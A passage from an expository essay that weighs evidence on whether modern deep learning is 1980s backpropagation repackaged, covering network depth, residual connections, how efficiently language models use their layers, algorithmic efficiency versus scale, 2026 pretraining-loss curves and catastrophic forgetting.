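It is reasonable to call all of these changes repairs, and Hanson takes much the same view of ReLUs and dropout. None of the changes alters the chain rule or gradient descent, and He and colleagues point out that anyone could build their networks with existing software without changing its training code. Most of the changes also fix the same fault, a product whose factors are too far from 1, which Hochreiter had diagnosed by 1991.

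The other reading is that the method didn't work at depth until these discoveries were made. The strongest evidence is the 34-layer comparison, because it holds the data, the parameters and the computation fixed. The residual connection is also hard to describe as a routine repair, because its inventors weren't sure what was causing the problem. They were already using the known remedies for vanishing gradients, and their deep networks still got worse as they added layers.

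Critics who call deep learning 1980s backpropagation under another name are nearly right about networks with five hidden layers, but wrong about networks with 56 layers. With five hidden layers, ordinary backpropagation set a record once it had a fast graphics card, plenty of distorted images, and a type of unit and starting weights from the 1990s. A plain 56-layer network had better units, normalisation and enough computing power, but still did worse than one with 20 layers. A 1986 sigmoid network of that depth would have done even worse, however fast the computer.

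The learning procedure is therefore old, but much of what makes it work in very deep networks is newer. This counts against the claim that today's networks have the same weaknesses as those of the 1980s, because one of the best-known weaknesses, an inability to benefit from many layers, has largely disappeared without anyone replacing backpropagation. Grossberg compares such repairs to epicycles, but a residual connection adds no adjustable parameters, which counts against the comparison.

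## What do extra layers add?

Residual connections made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers, but that doesn't show what the extra layers add. If a deep network only does what a wide, shallow one could do, critics can reasonably treat depth as just another way to make a network bigger.

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, over a fixed range of inputs. This seems to suggest that extra layers are unnecessary. For a function of one input, subtracting one steep sigmoid from another gives a bump, which is close to 1 between two points and close to 0 elsewhere. Adding together enough narrow bumps of different heights can approximate any continuous curve, much as the bars of a bar chart can follow its shape.

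However, the hidden layer needs enough units, and the theorem doesn't limit how many that might be. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

### Folding a line ten times

For some functions the number of units is enormous. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gives an example that starts with the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0:

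f(x) = 2x for x from 0 to ½, and f(x) = 2(1 − x) for x from ½ to 1

Two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

Below ½ only the first unit is active, and the slope is 2. Above ½ the second unit also becomes active, which changes the slope to −2.

The result can be fed into a second copy of the same two units. As x goes from 0 to ½, f(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy's output forms a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, f(x) falls back to 0, and the output forms another. The graph now has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so ten copies, with 20 units in total, produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces.

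A network with one hidden layer can't do this. Each ReLU has one bend, and the output unit only adds the ReLUs' outputs, so n units produce at most n + 1 straight pieces. It therefore needs at least 1,023 units to produce the same sawtooth. With 20 copies, the deep network has 40 units and the shallow one needs more than a million. In general, adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other can multiply them.

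Allowing the shallow network to approximate the function doesn't help much. Suppose we label 1,024 evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1. The deep network gets every label right. Telgarsky's bound implies that a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs gets at least a fifth of them wrong.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a more general result. For any whole number k, there is a network with about 2k³ layers and only a few units in each that a k-layer ReLU network cannot approximate closely unless it has more than about 2ᵏ units. The proof also covers convolutional networks. Telgarsky notes that support-vector machines amount to networks with a fixed number of layers, which is close to what LeCun meant when he called them shallow.

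The idea behind these proofs is older than the name "deep learning". In 1986, the same year as the well-known backpropagation paper, Johan Håstad proved a similar result for circuits of AND and OR gates. He showed that a shallow circuit needs exponentially many gates to work out whether the number of 1s in its input is odd or even.

None of this shows that useful tasks resemble a sawtooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general account of the theory of deep learning, makes this point about Telgarsky's theorem and adds that training may not find the compact deep solution even where one exists. Telgarsky also shows that functions like the sawtooth are fairly rare.

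The advantage also depends on how we measure a network. The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces rises and falls steeply, with a slope of 1,024 each way. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by the size of its weights instead of its number of units. By that measure, any network that computes this sawtooth scores more than a million, whatever its depth, and there is "little or no benefit from depth".

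Extra layers can let a network approximate some functions with far fewer units, though they don't extend the range of functions it can approximate. Only experiments can show whether the tasks people care about involve functions that benefit from depth in this way.

### An old network and a deeper one

Stephen Hanson thought the deep learning of around 2010 looked like backpropagation in huge networks, but he told Hinton that the layers seemed "terribly important". He recalled asking a former student at Google how the student's group improved its system. The student said they just added more layers. Hanson thought this sounded like a bad idea, but the student told him it worked.

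Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018) ran an unusually direct test of what extra layers add. In *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, they compared people, a 1980s-style network and a deeper network on the same task, learning by trial and error to sort pictures into two categories.

The task came in two versions. In a separable category, such as "red objects", the learner can consider one feature at a time and ignore irrelevant ones like size and texture. In an integral category, the features are closely related and the learner has to combine them. Whether an object is dangerous, for instance, depends on its sharpness, size and weight together, since a pin is sharp but much less dangerous than a hunting knife.

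People learn separable categories faster than non-separable ones. In 1993 the psychologist John Kruschke found that a backpropagation network with one hidden layer learned both kinds equally fast. Researchers took this as strong evidence that such networks couldn't model human attention, so some built attention into the network by hand.

Hanson and his co-authors repeated Kruschke's experiment. They used pictures of eight rectangles, which varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. In the separable version only one of these features mattered, and in the integral version both did. The older network had one hidden layer of eight units, and the deeper one added a second hidden layer of three. Both used sigmoids, ordinary backpropagation and the same learning rate.

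The next experiment used a richer set of pictures, 20 computer-generated faces of 50 × 50 pixels, which required larger networks. The older type of network now had 250 hidden units in one layer, and the deeper one had 134 in three layers.

| Learner | Rectangles | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| People | Separable faster | Separable faster |
| Network with one hidden layer | No difference | Separable faster |
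| Deeper network | Separable faster | Separable faster |

With the rectangles, adding one small layer to a 1980s network, while keeping the same learning procedure, removed a difference between the network and people that researchers had tried for years to fix by hand. This is evidence against the critics. But the old kind of network also behaved like people with the faces, without any extra layers, which supports the critics' view. Hanson and colleagues suggest that its larger size may explain this, since a network with more connections can devote some of them to the features that matter most.

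The rectangle experiment also has weaknesses. The extra layer was also a bottleneck, so we can't tell whether the depth or the narrowing made the difference. The deeper network did not behave much like people in other ways. It trained for 2,000 trials, against 50 for the shallow one, and was considerably slower than the people. Both networks stayed near chance for a long time before they improved, whereas people improved from the start.

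Hanson and his co-authors also looked at what the networks had learned. The first hidden layers of both networks picked out parts such as eyes, mouths and foreheads. In the deeper network, the second layer combined these parts, and the third contained something like a typical face for each of the two categories, neither of which was among the training pictures. This fits the textbook idea that successive layers learn more abstract representations, although two categories of faces are a very small test.

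Hanson told Hinton that deep networks also learn in a distinctive way, with accuracy rising slowly until a tipping point and then sharply. The 2018 experiment gives this only weak support. A different formula best fit each network's learning curve, but on the separable faces both formulas explained more than 98% of the variation in each curve.

### Shallow networks that copy deep ones

If a shallow network does worse than a deep one, it may be unable to represent a good solution, or training may have failed to find one. Ba and Caruana distinguished between these possibilities in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013). They first trained accurate deep networks, then trained networks with a single hidden layer to reproduce the deep networks' outputs.

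The shallow networks reached accuracy that only deep networks had achieved before, both in recognising speech sounds and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that He and colleagues later used. Some had no more parameters than the deep networks they copied. These shallow copies were also more accurate than shallow networks trained on the original data, even though that data contained the correct answers.

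This means that the shallow network could have represented a good solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana concluded that deep learning may work well partly because deep networks suit current training methods. Depth could make learning easier without always being essential. This can be consistent with the history of vanishing gradients, in which depth made learning harder. A few layers may help training find a good solution, while dozens make training difficult without the right fixes.

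The finding held up better for speech than for images. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) returned to CIFAR-10 with more accurate deep networks as teachers, and found that shallow networks couldn't imitate them nearly as well. Even with an excellent teacher to copy, a network needed several layers of convolution to perform among the best on images.

The shallow networks also learned by imitating a deep one. Nobody in these experiments found a way to train a shallow network to the same accuracy without a deep one to imitate, so even the successful imitations don't show that depth is unnecessary.

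### How much of their depth do language models use?

A language model may have dozens of layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen, and found little sign that the later layers do the most sophisticated work.

The main test was to skip one layer and see what changed. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, skipping a layer in the first half changed what the later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next word, but each seemed to make small adjustments to the probabilities without building much on the others' results.

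Csordás and his co-authors then looked at harder problems. They did not see the model use more of its layers as mathematics problems became more difficult, or when questions required chaining several facts together. We would expect it to use more layers when an answer takes several steps and each step needs the result of the one before.

They also trained simple linear maps to predict the signals in a 48-layer Qwen model from those in a 28-layer one. If the extra layers did something new, parts of the larger model should have been hard to predict. Instead, the best match for a layer was usually the one at the same relative depth in the other model, such as the middle layer of each, so the larger model looked like a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

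In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended the comparison to four sizes of Qwen 2.5, with 28 to 64 layers. They estimated where each model stopped building new features and started refining its answer. On a test of everyday language, this point came between 58% and 69% of the way through the layers, with no clear trend as the models grew. The point was about the same for harder problems and for versions trained to reason at length.

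These percentages are rough. Two other measures put the same point between 75% and 97% of the way up. For one small model, one of the measures gave an effective depth of a single layer on school mathematics, but 20 or more layers on both an easier test and a harder one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

If reasoning models don't use more of their layers, something else must explain their improvement. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the longer text these models write. A model runs through all its layers again for each new token, using the text from its earlier passes as input. Csordás and colleagues make the same point about chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps.

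A recurrent network of only three units can also produce Telgarsky's sawtooth if it runs enough times on its own output. Computing in many successive steps reduces the number of units needed, and stacking layers is only one way to do this.

### Why the late layers do so little

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to how most language models combine residual connections with normalisation. Each block receives a rescaled copy of a running total and adds its output to the original. The total therefore keeps growing, but the blocks' outputs don't grow with it, because their inputs are rescaled. Once the total is 100 times as large as a block's output, the block can change it by only about 1%.

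Residual connections keep gradients from vanishing, but as a side effect they let late blocks do very little. Each block multiplies the backward signal by 1 + F′, where F′ is the derivative of the function the block learns. A late block hardly changes its input, so F′ is close to zero and the signal passes through almost intact.

To check the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two small language models that differed only in where they rescaled the signal. In the first, which used the common arrangement of rescaling the input to each layer, they could remove almost any single layer after the first without much loss. In the second, which rescaled the total after each addition, the late layers were important and the early ones were easier to remove. They recommend keeping the common arrangement but shrinking the rescaled input more in later layers, so that the total grows more slowly. This improved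 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Results from 2026 confirm the problem but cast doubt on that solution. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that layers become less useful and more redundant as models get deeper. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers. The usual design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, and the one Sun and colleagues recommend got worse beyond 96. Only the paper's own design, also called LayerRoPE, kept improving almost all the way to 512 layers, though the result at that depth comes from a single training run.

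This weakness is new, which matters for the repackaging argument. The networks of 1986 couldn't have had it because they had no residual connections. They lost the error signal as it passed back through the layers, whereas today's models preserve it so well that some layers contribute little.

The evidence does not show that half of a language model is useless. *SimDiff* (2026) describes a method that removes a quarter of the layers from a 2023 model, LLaMA2-7B, and keeps over 91% of its performance. But Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that which layers seemed safe to remove depended more on the set-up used to judge them than on the choice of search method.

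The measured effect of extra layers also depends on the test. Csordás and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad multiple-choice exam but a larger one on mathematics. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that pruned models have trouble regaining their lost ability in written reasoning with a realistic amount of retraining. Extra layers do help, though less than one might expect from their number. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper ones generally perform better, even after allowing for other differences in size.

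Bengio told Hanson in 2022 that his aim in the early 2000s was for the top layers to represent the abstract concepts people use to understand the world, and that "we haven't achieved that". In the models that Csordás and colleagues studied, the top layers seem to serve mostly to choose the next word. That gives some support to Marcus's complaint that "deep" describes the network and not its concepts, although a model could still represent abstract concepts in its middle layers.

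### A thousand layers

The best evidence that depth can change what a network does comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Researchers there mostly use networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested networks of up to 1,024 layers.

The simulated robots had to reach goals without demonstrations or rewards. One network learned to distinguish the states that followed an action in the same attempt from states in other attempts, and so learned which actions led towards a goal. A second network used this to choose actions. Both had residual connections and normalisation.

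Networks of up to 64 layers did two to five times as well as four-layer networks at moving objects with a robot arm, more than 20 times as well in some long mazes, and more than 50 times as well on some tasks with a humanoid robot. The improvement often came in jumps. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. When a wall stood in the way, a 64-layer network struggled and fell, but a 256-layer network learned to vault over it.

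Widening the network couldn't substitute for adding layers. On the humanoid task, going from four layers to eight, with 256 units in each, worked better than widening the four layers to 2,048 units each. In a maze, the four-layer network estimated its progress by the straight-line distance to the goal, even when a wall blocked the way, while the 64-layer network had learned the route around the wall.

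Wang and colleagues also tested whether the deeper networks did better only because they explored more and so collected better data. They had one network collect all the data, then trained a deep and a shallow network on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the collector was shallow, both did badly. Depth therefore helped networks collect better data and learn more from that data.

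The benefit of extra layers also depended on the learning method. Several standard reinforcement learning algorithms gained nothing from more than four layers, and some got worse. Even with the successful method, extra layers helped little when the network learned from a fixed set of recorded data and couldn't explore, and the four-layer network was often the best.

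## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from new methods?

Other things besides depth have changed since the 1980s, most of them at the same time. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separated the effects of some of these changes by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 digit reader, perhaps the earliest practical use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images of handwritten digits.

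The original network misread 5.00% of the test digits and Karpathy's copy misread 4.09%. The error rates don't match exactly because the original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST instead, and because the 1989 paper left out some details of the design. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster.

Karpathy then kept the same images and tried to improve the network with what researchers had learned in the 33 years since. He replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, used a version of Adam, shifted the training images by up to a pixel, and added dropout and ReLUs. He also trained the old and new versions on 50,000 images.

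| Test error | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, more than the extra data did. But even in this tiny experiment, the value of more data depended on which methods were already in place. The extra images took 1.35 percentage points off the error of the old version and only 0.34 off that of the modern one. Dropout and shifted images both help to stop a network from memorising a small training set, as does a larger training set.

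Karpathy concluded that little had changed at the broadest level, since researchers still stacked layers of units and trained them with backpropagation and gradient descent. The obvious difference was size. The vision networks of 2022 had around a million times as many parameters and trained on roughly 100 million times as much pixel data. He had run out of easy improvements, and thought that going further would take a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

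That is close to what the critics say, but a digit reader with 9,760 parameters can only show how much the new methods help in a very small network.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much computation each year's methods need to reach the same performance. If a method from 2018 needs 100 units of computation to reach some error rate and a method from 2022 needs 25, efficiency has risen fourfold in four years, or doubled every two. Faster computers don't affect the result, because the measure counts arithmetic operations, not hours.

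Nobody trains every method at every size, so researchers fill the gaps with scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how the error falls as the computation grows. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the error, which researchers call the loss, and C is the computation. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never completely predictable. A and α are constants, and α determines how quickly extra computation brings the loss down towards the floor.

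Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method's loss is 8/C^(1/4) above the floor and a new method's is 8/C^(1/3). Because the exponents differ, the ratio of the first amount to the second grows as C increases.

| Loss above the floor | Computation, old method | Computation, new method | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 times |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 4 times |
| 1 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 times |

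The new method is the same in every row, but its gain is four times as large in the bottom row as in the top row. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row.

### Two estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on images with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. The paper compares this with an earlier survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and other problems. In that survey, better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, so large gains from methods are not unique to neural networks.

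*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Growth in computation still contributed more. Over the period, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient, while the computation used for training grew about 10 million times. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for a little under two-fifths of the combined increase.

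This is the simplest answer, but it may overstate the contribution of new methods. Larger budgets and better methods arrived together, so an analysis of published results can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. In a later note, Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated gain in efficiency by about a factor of ten.

### Where the factor of 22,000 came from

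Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, changed its parts back to older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change from LSTMs to Transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so these improvements overlap, as Karpathy's did. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of about 290 to explain.

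Their explanation is that the most important improvements work like the new method in the invented example. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same text and with the same kind of update rule. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the Transformers. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about 14% of an LSTM's loss above the floor and about 19% of a Transformer's. This difference compounds, so the factor of 7.9 for reaching a loss of 5.3 grew to 29 for reaching 4.4.

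A Transformer with parts from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's, so later refinements seem to have helped by about the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that size they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A better rule for dividing a budget between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6.

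In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger network rather than on more training text. With ten times the computation, the network would grow about 5.4 times and the training text about 1.9 times. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The revised rule makes little difference to small models but a lot to large ones. It is a new method, but it only specifies how to scale up, so its benefit can't sensibly be assigned to either method or scale.

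The total of 3,360 is rough because it depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments, which used around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations, at least 100,000 times fewer than the 2023 budget. If the true gap between the exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

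This is fairly close to the experiment Shalizi wanted, in which an older kind of model gets the resources of a large language model, except that the older model here is also a neural network. The result counts against Grossberg's claim that any reasonable model could handle most of deep learning's applications. The LSTM was a strong design and was trained with the same backpropagation on the same text, but if the curves hold, it would still have needed hundreds of times as much computation to keep up by 2023.

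The evidence supports Grossberg's view better at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new methods gave only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of hardware improvements. A good idea may therefore be hard to recognise on a small computer. For example, Karpathy's tiny Transformer did worse than the convolutional network on his 1989 digits.

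### Old designs with new parts

Gundlach and colleagues used an LSTM of the kind available in 2012. Other researchers have updated old designs to see whether these can match newer ones.

The best-known example for images is ConvNeXt, from 2022, when Transformers had begun to overtake convolutional networks. Zhuang Liu and colleagues started with a 50-layer residual network that classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Training it with the methods used for Transformers at the time raised this to 78.8%. They then changed the design one step at a time, mostly by borrowing details from Transformers, and reached 82.0%. A Transformer that needed about the same computation scored 81.3%. So attention wasn't essential for this task, and much of its apparent advantage came from other improvements introduced alongside it.

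Recurrent networks had a more basic handicap. An LSTM's gates depend on its output at the previous step, so it can't start step 100 until it has finished step 99, and a graphics card that could do thousands of calculations at once sits mostly idle. In 2024 Leo Feng, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the gates depend only on the current input. Each step then has the form

new s = a × old s + b

where the network can compute every a and b in advance. Two such steps combine into a single step of the same form:

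s₂ = a₂(a₁s₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A computer can therefore combine steps in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. The simplified networks trained far faster on long sequences and did about as well as much newer designs, though only on small tests.

Hochreiter, Maximilian Beck and others published a larger revision called xLSTM in the same year. One version of its memory works much like Schmidhuber's fast weights of 1991. xLSTM was competitive with Transformers trained on the same text, and in 2025 the group reported that it reached a given loss with less computation.

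These results show that the Transformer isn't the only design that scales well, but not that the LSTM of 1997 would have scaled equally well. The revised versions either drop the feature that made it slow or add a memory that it didn't have. The LSTM caught up with the help of these changes, which is also evidence that the changes matter.

### Better text

Some of the progress came from better training data rather than from larger budgets or better networks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe (the network design, update rule and other settings) and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

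Over six years, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient at 10¹⁹ operations, and better training recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. By 2025, datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model.

Choosing better examples doesn't change how a network learns, so the critics could count this as support for their view. But when they credit "huge databases", they usually mean the amount of data, and choosing better examples involves more than that.

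Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on network design hardly mattered. They think its main contribution was to make larger compute budgets usable. As networks and computer clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow. Much of the design research has aimed to remove these obstacles, and a comparison at one small compute budget can't show the benefit. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

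### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

The newest evidence comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, how well a model predicts is the best single measure of progress.

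The measure is easy to compute, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Given the beginning of a text, such as "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92.

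OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code, which it had held back from training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

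The improvement sped up in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the research organisation METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that February and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

Standard scaling laws suggest that the yearly falls in loss should instead get smaller if a company's budgets grow by the same factor each year and nothing else changes. In the invented example, multiplying the old method's computation by 16 lowers its loss above the floor from 4 to 2, and multiplying by 16 again lowers it only from 2 to 1. Either something else must have changed at OpenAI, or the budgets grew much faster than before.

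OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from new methods. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used. Without that, outsiders can't calculate how much more efficient the methods became.

LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of ordinary progress showed up on the chart within a few months, along with larger training runs that OpenAI could already afford. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the record well, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2,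 which came out almost three years apart.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of code for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI began to split text into larger tokens, which are harder to predict. If the chart doesn't correct for that, it may hide some of the progress after GPT-4. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a sudden fall in 2026.

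Twelve days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's rival Anthropic published its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports losses that also fall over time. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than the ones before it, according to a Chinese news report on the figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's results make it less likely that the fall at OpenAI is only a quirk of the company's test or a recovery from its earlier troubles.

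In the same report, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that people overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Better methods or better data must then explain more of Anthropic's progress than outsiders had assumed.

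Large gains in efficiency are possible. The company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the computation. The size of the gain depends on what the models have to predict. Magic's efficiency advantage over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 47-fold on private code and 15-fold on mathematical reasoning.

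Delayed improvements and larger training runs most likely combined to cause the fall at OpenAI, though only OpenAI knows how much each contributed. Either way, the fall is evidence against Somers's 2017 suggestion that researchers might already have got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation.

### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what models gain from later training. After pretraining, companies train their models with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first widely used reasoning models, show how much this can add. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

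Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure this carries over to the leading companies' models.

Between 2023 and late 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat, its models kept getting better mainly because of what the company did after pretraining. This was a change of method, although the basic rule for learning from rewards dates from 1992. It also required a lot of computation and a pretrained network that could already solve some of the problems, because a model that solves none of them gets no rewards to learn from.

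### Can scale and method be separated?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects the conventional model, in which capability is the quality of the methods multiplied by the amount of computation, because so many improvements have favoured large computing budgets. Under the conventional model, credit would be easy to divide, since the two contributions would add up to the total on a logarithmic scale. The paper considers an extreme alternative in which better methods raise capability only while there is enough computation to take advantage of them.

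The share of progress credited to a new method can depend on whether the method or the budget is assumed to change first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory moves from an old method with 16 units of computation to a new one with 4,096, and its loss above the floor drops from 4 to 0.5, which is three halvings. If the budget grows first, the loss falls to 1 under the old method, and the new method then supplies the last halving, or a third of the progress. If the method changes first, the loss falls only to about 3.17 before the budget grows, so the method's share is a ninth. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

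Gundlach and colleagues found an even stronger case of this in a series of ever larger Transformers with mixtures of experts. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Both comparisons use the same models, and only the amount of computation grows.

The problem is much smaller over short periods. In another example with invented numbers, from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a company triples its budget in a year. That year's new methods look about 3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new budget and 2.5 times as efficient at the old budget. A company that makes the comparison every few months can separate the effect of scale from the effect of new methods quite well.

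The repackaging argument compares networks forty years apart, and computing power and data grew by many orders of magnitude in that time. When Grossberg credits fast computers and huge databases, he considers that growth before any new methods, and assumes the old networks could have made use of it. There is reason to doubt this, because plain 56-layer networks did worse than 20-layer ones. Crediting the new methods is difficult too, because in Karpathy's experiment 33 years of them only cut a digit reader's mistakes from 82 to 32.

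## Do today's networks still forget what they learned and resist explanation?

Grossberg argues that backpropagation itself makes deep learning networks forget what they learned and makes them hard to explain. If he is right, networks trained with backpropagation should have both faults whatever their size, data or design. Forgetting is easier to test, because psychologists measured it in a 1980s network and other researchers have since measured it in language models.

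### Adding 1, then adding 2

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a backpropagation network with 50 hidden units to do simple arithmetic. It learned addition when they mixed all the sums together. They then tried teaching it in two stages, which they thought was closer to how children learn. They first trained it on 17 sums that involve a 1, such as 1 + 7, until it got them all right, and then only on sums that involve a 2.

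French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes a network that learned one set of sums and was then trained on a second. Within five rounds of training on the second set, its correct answers on the first fell from 100% to 20%. After another five rounds they were down to 1%, and by 15 rounds the network got none of the old sums right. People forget much more slowly. In a 1959 experiment, people who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives forgot the old pairs gradually as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

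Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the addition experiment with 16 sums in each set. The network's score on the old sums fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the new ones, and to 2.8 after five. But it hadn't lost the old sums completely. When they returned to training alongside some unfamiliar ones, its accuracy on the old sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes.

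They then introduced new sums while gradually phasing out the old ones, as arithmetic textbooks do. After 35 further passes without any sums involving a 1, the network still got 91% of those sums right. So the catastrophic forgetting depended heavily on keeping the two sets strictly separate. French adds that later experiments found cases where networks could not relearn the old material so easily.

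### Why new learning overwrites old

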